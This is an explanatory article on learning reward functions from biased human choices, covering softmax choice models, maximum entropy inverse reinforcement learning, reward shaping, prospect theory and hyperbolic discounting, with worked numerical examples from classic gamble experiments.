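# Learning reward functions from large datasets of biased human choices

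## What does it mean to describe irrational choices with a reward function?

A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions that a person wants more. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers estimate these functions from records of people's choices, such as which route they drove, which of two gambles they took or which post they clicked. The researchers usually assume that people mostly choose the action with the highest number. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented many ways people deviate from this pattern, and many of these deviations go in the same direction across people.

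A reward function can still help to describe people who choose irrationally if it is paired with a choice model that accounts for the gap between what they want and what they do. The choice model is the rule that turns a reward function into choices, including errors. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from having to infer both the reward function and the choice model from the same record of choices.

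### Rewards, policies and likelihoods

The field's standard model is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone who acts step by step in an uncertain world. It consists of a list of states (the situations that can arise), a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. For example, for a person in a kitchen in the evening, the state is what the cupboard holds and how hungry the person is, and the actions are to open a large bag of crisps, open a small one, or go to bed. Opening the large bag brings some pleasure now and changes which states are likely tomorrow.

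A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, on hungry evenings when both bags are in the cupboard, this person might open the large one 70% of the time. An observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, but can't observe the reward function directly.

To connect the two, add to an action's immediate reward the discounted value of the states it leads to, and write Q(s, a) for the total value of action a in state s. For a one-off choice with no future, Q is just the reward. A perfectly rational chooser takes the action with the highest Q every time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes a hopeless statistical model: people in what looks like the same state do different things, and the model gives probability zero to all but the best action.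 The usual repair is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or noisily rational choice:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the person, and β sets how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 every action is equally likely; as β grows, the best action takes nearly the whole probability. With two options the formula reduces to

ln(P₁ / P₂) = β × (Q₁ − Q₂)

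The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing the first option, which is proportional to the difference in value between the two options. The chance of choosing the worse option is therefore close to one half when the values are nearly equal, and it falls toward zero as the difference grows.

The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each choice in the dataset. If 60 of 77 people take one option and the model gives that option probability q, the likelihood is q⁶⁰ × (1 − q)¹⁷, which peaks at q = 60/77, or about 78%. Fitting a reward function usually means searching for the rewards and the β that maximize the likelihood.

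The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1938 that economists should infer preferences from behaviour, an approach known as revealed preference. Daniel McFadden's random utility model of 1973 gave the idea a statistical form. Each option has a utility plus a random shock that the chooser knows and the observer does not, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. When the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax formula. John Rust extended the result to sequences of choices in 1987. In this tradition, the chooser always picks the best option, and choices look random only because the observer is missing information. The same probabilities can equally describe someone who makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the options are close in utility.

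Machine learning researchers took up the problem later with inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a program to maximise a reward function that its designers supply. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that behaviour is optimal, but even this doesn't identify a single reward function, since many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any policy optimal. Most algorithms since then have assumed that behaviour is some noisy version of optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats these choice models as misspecified for real people, meaning that they differ from the process that produced the data.

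### Predicting people and serving them

Researchers use these tools on the same data for two quite different purposes. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do from assumptions about their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer people's goals from their actions. An engineer needs a forward model to build a robot that keeps out of people's way, and an inverse model to build a program that shops for someone.

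Predicting choices may not require a reward function. With enough observations, a program can copy the policy directly, which is called imitation learning. A reward function becomes useful to a forecaster when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has varied the rate too little for anyone to forecast the effect of a cut from past cuts. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other tax regimes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would increase revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most Danes better off. The revenue and emissions forecasts depend on how well the fitted function predicts choices, while the welfare result also requires the function to represent what Danes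 want.

A reward function can predict a person's choices without capturing what the person wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner loves Doritos, cannot stop eating them while any are within reach, and has always coped by keeping only a few small bags. The pantry logs each bag eaten and orders larger ones. It predicts consumption well, but the owner ends up half wishing that someone would take the pantry away.

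Two accounts fit the pantry's record. In the first, large bags carry a high reward and the owner chooses rationally. In the second, the reward is modest and the choice model treats whatever is within reach as hard to resist. Both can give the same probabilities, and hence the same likelihood, for every evening on record, but they lead to opposite shopping lists. Recording more evenings will not distinguish between them. Kleinberg et al. stress that extra data improve predictions of behaviour without clarifying the state of mind behind it, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem either.

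Expert judgment raises the same difficulty. Kleinberg et al. report that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, so a program that learns to predict their diagnoses also learns the errors they make when tired. Testing it on held-out data (X-rays not used in training) would not reveal the problem, because the same tired radiologists diagnosed those too. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour fail to reflect them when psychological biases affect the decisions. A system meant to serve people must first separate their errors from their preferences.

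### Noise and bias in a pair of gambles

Random noise is easier to separate out than systematic bias. Noise scatters choices in both directions, so a softmax model can account for it with a lower β, but no value of β can account for a bias that pushes choices the same way each time. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, give a pair of problems where you can show the difference with a few lines of arithmetic.

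A group of 77 students chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. A second group of 81 chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The researchers told each group that one in ten participants, picked at random, would play for real money. In the first group, 78% chose the $30 option, compared with 42% in the second.

Taking the sure $30 is no mistake in itself, although the gamble is worth $36 on average. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, lets a person attach any utility u to an amount of money and weights that utility by its probability. Someone who prefers the sure thing simply has a u(30) above 0.8 × u(45). The trouble lies in the combination, because the second problem is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero, and the advantage of the $30 option is:

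First problem: u(30) − 0.80 × u(45)

Second problem: 0.25 × u(30) − 0.20 × u(45)

The second line is exactly a quarter of the first. Whatever utilities one picks, the two have the same sign.

Adding softmax noise cannot explain this reversal, because it can move a majority towards an even split but not past it. Under softmax, log-odds are proportional to the advantage. The 78% share in the first problem has log-odds of ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27. In the second problem the log-odds should be a quarter of that, 0.32, which corresponds to a share of 58%. The observed share is 42%, which has log-odds of −0.32. Adjusting u or β does not help, because the two enter only through their product, and the first problem has already fixed that product at 1.27.

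The groups were small, so chance could explain the result. When fitted to both problems at once, softmax expected utility predicts shares of 74% and 57%. A model that fits each share separately makes the same 158 choices about forty times as likely. This is good but not overwhelming evidence against softmax expected utility. The evidence that the majority switched is weaker than the evidence that the share fell from 78%, because the new majority was only 47 people to 34.

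Letting people differ does not help much either. Suppose everyone follows softmax expected utility with their own u and β. If 78% choose the $30 option in the first problem, the lowest possible share choosing it in the second is about 55%. Reaching that minimum requires an odd population in which 14% always gamble. The other 86% choose the $30 option with probability 0.91 in the first problem, where it is certain, and 0.64 in the second, where the chances are smaller.

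Other kinds of noise do change the verdict, and economists still disagree about them. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares several. Softmax adds noise to the value of each gamble as a whole, while Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility model adds it to the utility of the money. In their model, the noise shrinks in the second problem along with the differences in expected utility, so the predicted share choosing the $30 option stays at 78%. Even a fall to 58% would then count as a bias. A more permissive model could assume that 78% of people truly prefer the $30 option both times, that nearly half of them pick the wrong gamble in the second problem, and that nobody errs the other way. The share choosing the $30 option would then fall to 0.78 × 0.54 = 0.42, so a fall to 42% would be consistent with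 expected utility.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that such a lenient test detects hardly anything. When they simulated a chooser who clearly violates expected utility, the lenient test rejected the theory in 3 of 10,000 runs, while a test that looks for a switch in the majority choice rejected it in 9,727. They also prove that a wide range of noise models, including softmax, cannot produce such a switch in an expected-utility chooser. The test for a switch seems better to me.

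Whether the pattern appears also depends on which gambles experimenters choose. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 143 experimental designs with this structure and found the effect in 59%, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. The effect is more common when the experimenter scales the probabilities down a lot and sets the two prizes close together. Applying the majority test to the same designs, Echenique and Tserenjigmid count a switch in 41% and a reverse switch in 7%. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) had 900 participants value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of this kind. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that noise can distort such valuations too. But they concede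 that the choice of gambles matters, since even a simulated chooser with a built-in distortion of probabilities reversed preference in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. A real bias could therefore appear only occasionally in a dataset of randomly drawn gambles.

Tversky and Kahneman call their result the certainty effect. Prospect theory, their alternative to expected utility, accommodates it by replacing probabilities with decision weights. In a third version of the problem, another 85 students considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage, and 74% of them chose the $30. Overall, this version offers a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, the same as the problem in which 42% chose the $30. Any rule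 that depends only on the prizes and their overall probabilities makes the same prediction for both versions, so it cannot reproduce both percentages.

We also can't tell from the percentages which answer people would stand by. Tversky and Kahneman discuss the same effect in protection against hazards, and remark that it is hard to tell whether people value eliminating a risk too much or reducing it too little. Someone who only forecasts choices can keep a separate number for each wording, but a program that buys insurance on someone's behalf has to decide which one to act on.

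## Can a reward function reproduce any pattern of choices, however biased?

Yes, if the choice model is softmax and people take every option at least occasionally. Give each action a reward equal to the natural logarithm of the probability with which people take it:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

Here π is the observed policy, and the reward is its logarithm. With β = 1, softmax exponentiates the reward, which recovers the observed probabilities, then divides by their sum, which is one. Of the students, 78% chose a sure $30 and 22% chose a gamble, so the rewards for the two options are ln 0.78 = −0.25 and ln 0.22 = −1.51. Only the gap between the rewards matters (1.27, calculated before rounding them), since adding a constant to both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

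The same method works for sequences of choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that it reproduces any policy that gives every action a positive probability. An action that nobody ever takes would need a reward of minus infinity.

Softmax expected utility could not fit the pair of gambles because it constrains how the reward gaps in the two problems relate to each other. The log-probability reward has no such constraint because it treats the second problem as a separate state, where choice rates of 42% and 58% give rewards of −0.87 and −0.54. It would fit a third wording just as easily.

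An unrestricted reward function has more free numbers than the policy it has to reproduce. With n states and k actions in each, a policy has n × (k − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. A reward function has n × k, so there is always a solution, with n numbers to spare. Such a reward function only restates the policy, and it makes no prediction for a state that is missing from the data. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator". A good fit is evidence about people only if the researcher has restricted the reward function enough that it could have fitted badly.

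### Three ways to train on the same reward

Whether a program trained on this reward reproduces the human shares depends on what it maximises. Let q be the probability that the program takes the sure $30.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, −0.25q − 1.51(1 − q), which rises linearly with q, so the best policy is q = 1. The program therefore always takes the more common option, and would earn less reward if it matched the human rate of 78%. Any Markov decision process likewise has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows an observer which action is best, but not by how much.

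A second objective adds the entropy of the program's policy to the expected reward. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: it is zero for a certain choice and highest for an even split. Writing q(a) for the program's probability of action a, the objective becomes

Σ q(a) × [ln π(a) − ln q(a)] = −KL(q ‖ π)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest only when the program's shares equal the human ones. This requires the entropy bonus to have a weight of one. With a weight of one half, the program would take the sure $30 in 93% of cases, and with a weight of two, in 65%.

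Under the third objective, the program forecasts a person's choice instead of making one. It states a probability q that the person will take the sure $30, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually chose. Its average score is 0.78 × ln q + 0.22 × ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.78. No entropy bonus is needed, because the program is now choosing q rather than choosing between the options. The average score is also the log-likelihood per choice, so maximizing it is maximum likelihood estimation.

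The table gives the score on each objective for three values of q.

| Objective | q = 50% | q = 78% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −0.88 | −0.53 | **−0.25** |
| Expected reward plus entropy | −0.19 | **0** | −0.25 |
| Log score of a forecast | −0.69 | **−0.53** | −∞ |

The entropy objective is less practical here because computing its reward requires already knowing the human shares, whereas the forecast objective needs only individual choices.

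The logarithm also matters, because if the reward were the probability itself, the program's average score would be 0.78q + 0.22(1 − q), which is highest when it forecasts 100%. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two rewards for language models that learn from reference answers. The log reward matches the criterion used in pretraining, while a model learns nothing from the plain probability if it starts out giving the right answer almost no chance. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) applies the forecasting approach to people's choices between gambles, rewarding a language model based on the choice probabilities it states as numbers.

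### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In practice, researchers rarely give every action in every state its own reward. They describe each action by features φ(s, a), such as a route's travel time and tolls, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ · φ(s, a), and then look for the weights θ. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the most widely used method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008 and extended it in 2010 to environments where chance affects what happens next.

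The method starts from a constraint. The fitted policy must collect, on average, the same discounted total of each feature as the people in the data:

E_model[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = E_data[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over time steps t. All policies that satisfy this constraint earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. Usually many policies satisfy it, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond matching the required averages.

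For a one-off choice the derivation takes a few lines. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraint and a multiplier μ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then maximise

−Σ q(a) ln q(a) + θ · (Σ q(a) φ(a) − φ_data) + μ × (Σ q(a) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero gives ln q(a) = θ · φ(a) + μ − 1, so q(a) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(a)). This is softmax choice, although nobody assumed it at the start, and the multipliers θ are the reward weights. For sequences the result is the same, with total value in place of immediate reward:

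Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

V is a "soft" maximum of the values of the available actions, and the policy is exp(Q − V).

Maximum likelihood leads to the same weights. The log-likelihood of one observed choice a is θ · φ(a) − ln Σ exp(θ · φ(a′)). Its derivative with respect to θ is φ(a) − Σ q(a′) φ(a′), the observed features minus their expected value under the model. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same result holds for sequences when the dataset is large. The algorithm solves for the policy under the current weights, computes the expected feature counts, moves the weights in the direction of the observed counts minus the expected counts, and repeats. The constraint holds when this difference reaches zero.

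In the earlier student example, the model has a single feature that equals 1 for the sure $30 and 0 for the gamble. At θ = 0, the model predicts a feature count of 0.5 per student, but the observed count is 0.78. Because the prediction is 0.28 too low, fitting raises θ to 1.27, where the model predicts that 78% of students choose the sure $30.

The features therefore determine which biases the fitted model can reproduce. If every action in every state has its own feature, matching the counts means matching every choice probability, and the result is equivalent to the log-probability reward. With fewer features, the model matches the averages but may get individual situations wrong. It can still predict well with a short list of features. Rawat and Rust report that when Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes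 in held-out data.

John Rust's 1987 models of sequences of choices, which economists call dynamic discrete choice models, lead to the same equations for V, the policy and the likelihood. In these models, the entropy bonus is the average unseen shock in favour of the option chosen. When people take an option with probability q, the average shock in its favour among those who take it is −ln q (for shocks with mean zero and scale one). On this reading, the 22% who gambled had stronger unseen reasons on average (1.51) than the 78% who took the sure $30 (0.25). Rawat and Rust prefer this reading because they see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. Choice data alone can't show which reading is right, since both give the same likelihood.

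The 2008 version of the method has a flaw that could be mistaken for a human bias. It maximises the entropy of whole sequences of events, including the entropy that comes from chance. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a traveller who can take a long, safe path or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The 2008 formula treats the lucky outcome as something the traveller can choose for a small fixed penalty of ln 2. It can therefore predict that people will take the shortcut even when the goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100. The 2010 version fixes this by counting only the randomness in people's actions.

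### What the fitted reward leaves out

The n spare numbers in the earlier count matter once circumstances change. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s)

The added part, called a shaping term, lowers the total value of every action in state s by the same amount, h(s), so the differences between action values stay the same and so does the softmax policy. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that in a fixed environment with a known entropy weight, every reward function that produces a given policy is the log-probability reward plus some shaping term. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds an estimator on this result, using a least-squares rule to select one of these reward functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)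 extends the result to continuous states and actions.

An example with two states shows what is at stake. Each evening a person is either rested or tired, and either goes to bed early or stays up. An early night means being rested the next day, and a late one means being tired. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose the person gets 4 points for a day spent rested and 1 point for staying up. Going to bed early gives up 1 point tonight and gains 4 tomorrow, worth 2 after discounting. The net advantage is 1, so softmax choice predicts an early night 73% of the time. The log-probability reward makes the same prediction with quite different numbers:

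| | Points for rest and fun | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, early night | 4 | −0.31 |
| Rested, stay up | 5 | −1.31 |
| Tired, early night | 0 | −0.31 |
| Tired, stay up | 1 | −1.31 |
| *Early nights in ordinary weeks* | 73% | 73% |
| *Early nights on holiday* | 27% | 73% |

The second column of numbers is the first plus a shaping term, with h = 8.63 for rested and 4.63 for tired. On holiday the person can sleep in, and wakes rested whatever time they went to bed. Under the first reward function, an early night then has no benefit and staying up is still fun, so early nights fall to 27%. The log-probability reward predicts no change, because it includes the benefit of being rested tomorrow in the reward for going to bed early.

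Recalculating the shaping term for the new environment would make it harmless. Gleave and Toyer prove that a shaping term based on the actual next state leaves softmax behaviour unchanged in every environment. The error comes from a reward table with each action's old consequences built in.

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2018, trains a network to distinguish human actions from a program's, while the program learns to make its actions harder to distinguish. At the ideal end point, the network's score for each action is the log-probability reward. To get a reward that still works when conditions change, Fu and colleagues split the score into a reward and a shaping term, and kept only the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test Fu and colleagues ran on a simulated four-legged robot that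 lost the use of two legs after training. A program trained with an earlier adversarial method failed completely, while one that relearned from the reward Fu and colleagues had kept learned a new way to crawl. The method's guarantee requires that chance play no part in what happens next and that the reward depend only on the state, so it wouldn't cover the sleeper above, who gets a point for an action.

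Another remedy is to observe people in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough in the consequences of actions or in the discount factor. Watching the sleeper through both ordinary weeks and holidays would meet this condition. Econometricians more often assume a value for the reward of one action in each state, such as zero for leaving a market. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but can mispredict behaviour in a new environment. Both remedies assume that the choice model is known, and the ambiguity is larger when that model has to be inferred too.

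### Adding a third option

Fixed rewards also restrict what softmax can predict when the set of options changes. The ratio of two options' probabilities is

P(a) / P(b) = exp(Q(a) − Q(b))

This formula doesn't include any other options on the menu. If people split 78% to 22% between two options, and a new option then takes 10% of choices, the old options must fall to 70.2% and 19.8%, which keeps their ratio at about 3.5.

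Real choices often break this rule. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described one such pattern, the decoy effect, in 1982. Say people split evenly between a small flat near work and a large flat far away. The agent then adds a third flat with the same price and commute as the large one but slightly less space. Hardly anyone wants it, but it makes the large flat look better. If the shares become 35% for the small flat, 60% for the large one and 5% for the decoy, the ratio of large to small rises from 1 to about 1.7.

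Differences between people can explain a change in the ratio, since a new option may appeal mainly to those who would otherwise have picked one particular existing option. But they can't explain why the large flat's share rose, because under softmax with fixed rewards, a new option lowers each person's chance of choosing any existing option, and so lowers the average across people.

A reward function can reproduce the decoy effect only if an option's reward depends on the menu. The log-probability reward does this by treating each menu as a separate state, so the large flat's reward is ln 0.50 = −0.69 on the first menu and ln 0.60 = −0.51 on the second. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, so this approach needs 5,110 reward parameters, compared with ten if each option had a fixed reward. Those parameters can't predict choices from a menu that includes an eleventh option. To predict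 choices from new menus, a researcher needs a rule for how the other options change an option's reward, and that rule is a hypothesis about the bias.

### Rewards that vary

Another way to enrich a reward function is to replace each reward value with a distribution. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026; first posted in 2025) does this to capture behaviour that depends on risk. An animal may avoid a feeding spot because it provides little food on average, or because the amount is unpredictable. Standard methods match only average returns (a return is the discounted total of rewards), so they can't represent the second reason.

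Their method compares whole distributions of returns. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold z, it is no more likely to fall at or below z. With F(z) for the probability of a return of z or less, the method measures how far the demonstrator falls short of dominating the program:

∫ max(0, F_demonstrator(z) − F_program(z)) dz

One step of training adjusts the reward distributions to reduce this shortfall, with a penalty for moving away from a prior guess. Another step improves the program's policy under a risk measure chosen in advance. In the main experiments, this measure is the average of the worst 5% of returns, plus an entropy bonus.

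The first test used a five-by-five grid with two goals, one of which gave a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. The method recovered both goals and the high variance of the risky one from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse program, nine of which went to the reliable goal. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which also fits a distribution of rewards but matches only average returns, recovered the means reasonably well but missed the variance and estimated high rewards in a corner that had none.

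The second test used 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena, together with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. The method used only the behaviour to infer rewards. Its average rewards correlated with average dopamine levels at around 0.3, higher than for the alternatives, and its reward distributions were closer in shape to the dopamine data than those of the Bayesian method. Although the correlation is modest, behaviour alone gave some information about the dopamine signal.

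In the third test, simulated robots learned from ten demonstrations in tasks with rare, heavy penalties. On the running task, the method scored 3,469, close to the demonstrator's 3,540, while direct imitation scored 2,828 and the two rival inverse methods scored 1,259 and 826. Most of the advantage disappeared when the method matched averages instead of whole distributions. On the standard running task, which has no random penalties, the method scored 7,779, while a rival that used extra data scored 11,231. The method caught up when given the same amount of data.

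The grid result depends on an assumption about risk. A lower average reward at the risky goal would explain the same nine trips out of ten. The method infers variance there because the researchers built the demonstrator to dislike risk and gave the method that information. Wu and colleagues report that the method still performs well as long as the assumed attitude to risk isn't too far from the real one, and they leave learning that attitude from the data to future work. They also say that the method doesn't recover a unique true reward. None of the three tests used human choices, and people's attitude to risk is usually unknown.

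## How can particular biases be written into the likelihood?

A researcher who doesn't know a person's attitude to risk can estimate it from the same choices used to learn the reward function. The researcher adds a few parameters to the choice model, each measuring one named bias, and fits them together with the reward weights. This model is more flexible than one that treats people as rational apart from noise, but less flexible than one that gives every action in every situation its own reward. Because the same few parameters apply to every choice in the dataset, the model makes testable predictions about new situations.

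Write θ for the reward weights and b for the bias parameters. The log-likelihood of the observed choices is

L(θ, b) = Σ ln P(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ, b)

where the sum runs over the choices i in the data. Maximum likelihood now searches for the best θ and b together. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each pair a probability before any data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior. The posterior keeps every pair that fits reasonably well. That helps when a strong bias with one reward function predicts much the same choices as a weak bias with another.

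Most of the work goes into writing P, and psychologists have supplied formulas for several biases.

### Risk

As well as replacing probabilities with decision weights w(p), prospect theory replaces the utility of money with a value function v(x). A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth w(p) × v(x). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use these formulas:

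v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and −λ × (−x)^ρ for losses

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. If λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If c is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Setting all three to 1 gives the expected amount of money.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. Each student compared 56 two-outcome gambles, half involving gains and half losses, with lists of sure amounts. The amount at which the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount gave the gamble's cash value. The median estimates were ρ = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With those estimates, the formulas give cash values of $10, $37 and $77 for a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of $100. The students' median cash values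 were $14, $36 and $78.

The same numbers reverse the preference in the pair of gambles from the first section:

| | $30 option | $45 option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem (100% or 80%) | 1.00 × 19.9 = **19.9** | 0.61 × 28.5 = 17.3 |
| Second problem (25% or 20%) | 0.29 × 19.9 = 5.8 | 0.26 × 28.5 = **7.4** |

Both problems use the same values for the money, so the reversal comes from the weights. Dividing the chance of winning by four cuts the weight on the $30 prize by a factor of 3.4, because the prize is no longer certain, but cuts the weight on the $45 prize by a factor of only 2.3. According to Tversky and Kahneman's general condition, the preference reverses if v(30)/v(45) lies between w(0.80)/w(1) and w(0.20)/w(0.25). Here v(30)/v(45) is 0.70, and the two ratios of weights are 0.61 and 0.90.

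Softmax choice turns these values into a likelihood. With only β fitted, the model predicts that 73% and 35% of people take the $30 option, compared with the observed 78% and 42%. The 158 choices are about eleven times as likely under this model as under softmax expected utility, which also has one free parameter. The comparison slightly favors prospect theory, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the weighting function to accommodate this kind of result.

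Prospect theory also needs a reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. In another report, Tversky and Kahneman told 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and then choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. They told another 128 to imagine being $500 richer and choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for sure and an even chance of ending up $300 or $500 richer. But 72% of the first group took the sure option, compared with 36% of the second. The formulas reproduce this switch if people count gains and losses from the imagined starting amount. The sure gain is then worth 57.5 and the gamble 44.5, while the sure loss is worth −129 and the gamble −108.

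A researcher who writes this into a likelihood has to specify the reference point, which ordinary choice data rarely record. The two-stage game in the first section needs a further rule. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignore the first stage and choose as if they had already reached the second. A model could include the probability that someone does this as another parameter.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to sequences of actions. They simulated agents crossing a grid with known rewards, generated 10,000 sample paths, and estimated each agent's value function by maximum likelihood. The fitted model always got the most likely path right, but it recovered the action probabilities less accurately for the prospect-theory function (average error between 0.026 and 0.144) than for a simple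 exponential one (below 0.01). Mazumdar and colleagues attribute this to the prospect-theory curve becoming infinitely steep at the reference point, which causes problems for gradient-based methods. They also fitted the exponential function to an agent that followed prospect theory, and it reproduced the agent's most likely path exactly, so matching someone's usual route is weak evidence for a particular formula.

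Tversky and Kahneman were wary of their own estimates and called fitting such a complex model "problematic". Unrestricted curves require estimating too many numbers for each person, while with a fixed formula, a bad fit could mean that either the theory or the formula is wrong. Neural networks fitted to risky choices don't need a formula chosen in advance, but they need far more data than 25 students can provide.

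### Time

People often plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close. The discount factor in a standard Markov decision process cannot produce this, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly a person favours the present. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them now. On day 0, $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23 and $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but on day 30 they prefer the $100.

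How the person responds depends on whether they foresee this. A naive agent assumes its future self will rank the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 12, with k = 1 per step. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the cafe is five, and the direct route to the cafe passes the shop.

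| | Doughnut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, direct route | 6/4 = 1.5 | 12/6 = **2.0** |
| At the shop door | 6/1 = **6.0** | 12/3 = 4.0 |
| From the start, six-step detour | | 12/7 = 1.7 |

The naive agent sets off for the cafe and ends up eating a doughnut. The sophisticated agent knows that the direct route would end in a doughnut, worth only 1.5 as judged from the start, so it takes the detour. An observer who assumed rational choice would struggle to explain either path. The naive agent's path is a roundabout way to get a doughnut if there is a nearer shop, and the sophisticated agent's path is a roundabout way to reach the cafe.

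Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a likelihood for such paths. Their agents choose by softmax, and the value of an action is

Q(s, a; d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[Q(s′, a′; d + 1)]

where U is the reward. The two types differ only in how the agent predicts its next action a′. The naive agent uses the values as they look now, with delay d + 1, and the sophisticated agent uses the values as they will look then, with delay 0. An agent may also have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. The model puts a uniform prior on the rewards, the beliefs, k, the amount of noise and the agent's type, and computes a joint posterior from a path.

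In the example above, a naive agent takes the direct route and gives in to the doughnut only if the cafe is worth between 9 and 18. Below 9 it heads for the doughnut from the start, and above 18 it walks past. With k = 3, this range is 9.6 to 42. A cafe worth 12 with moderate impatience and a cafe worth 30 with strong impatience therefore produce the same path. Evans and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their posterior, where the data fit best when the cafe's reward and k rise together.

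They then tested the model on three short episodes in which someone ate at a doughnut chain twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, but their model, which includes it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 human judges who saw the same episodes, 54% said the cafe, which is close to the model's figure but, with so few judges, also indistinguishable from an even split.

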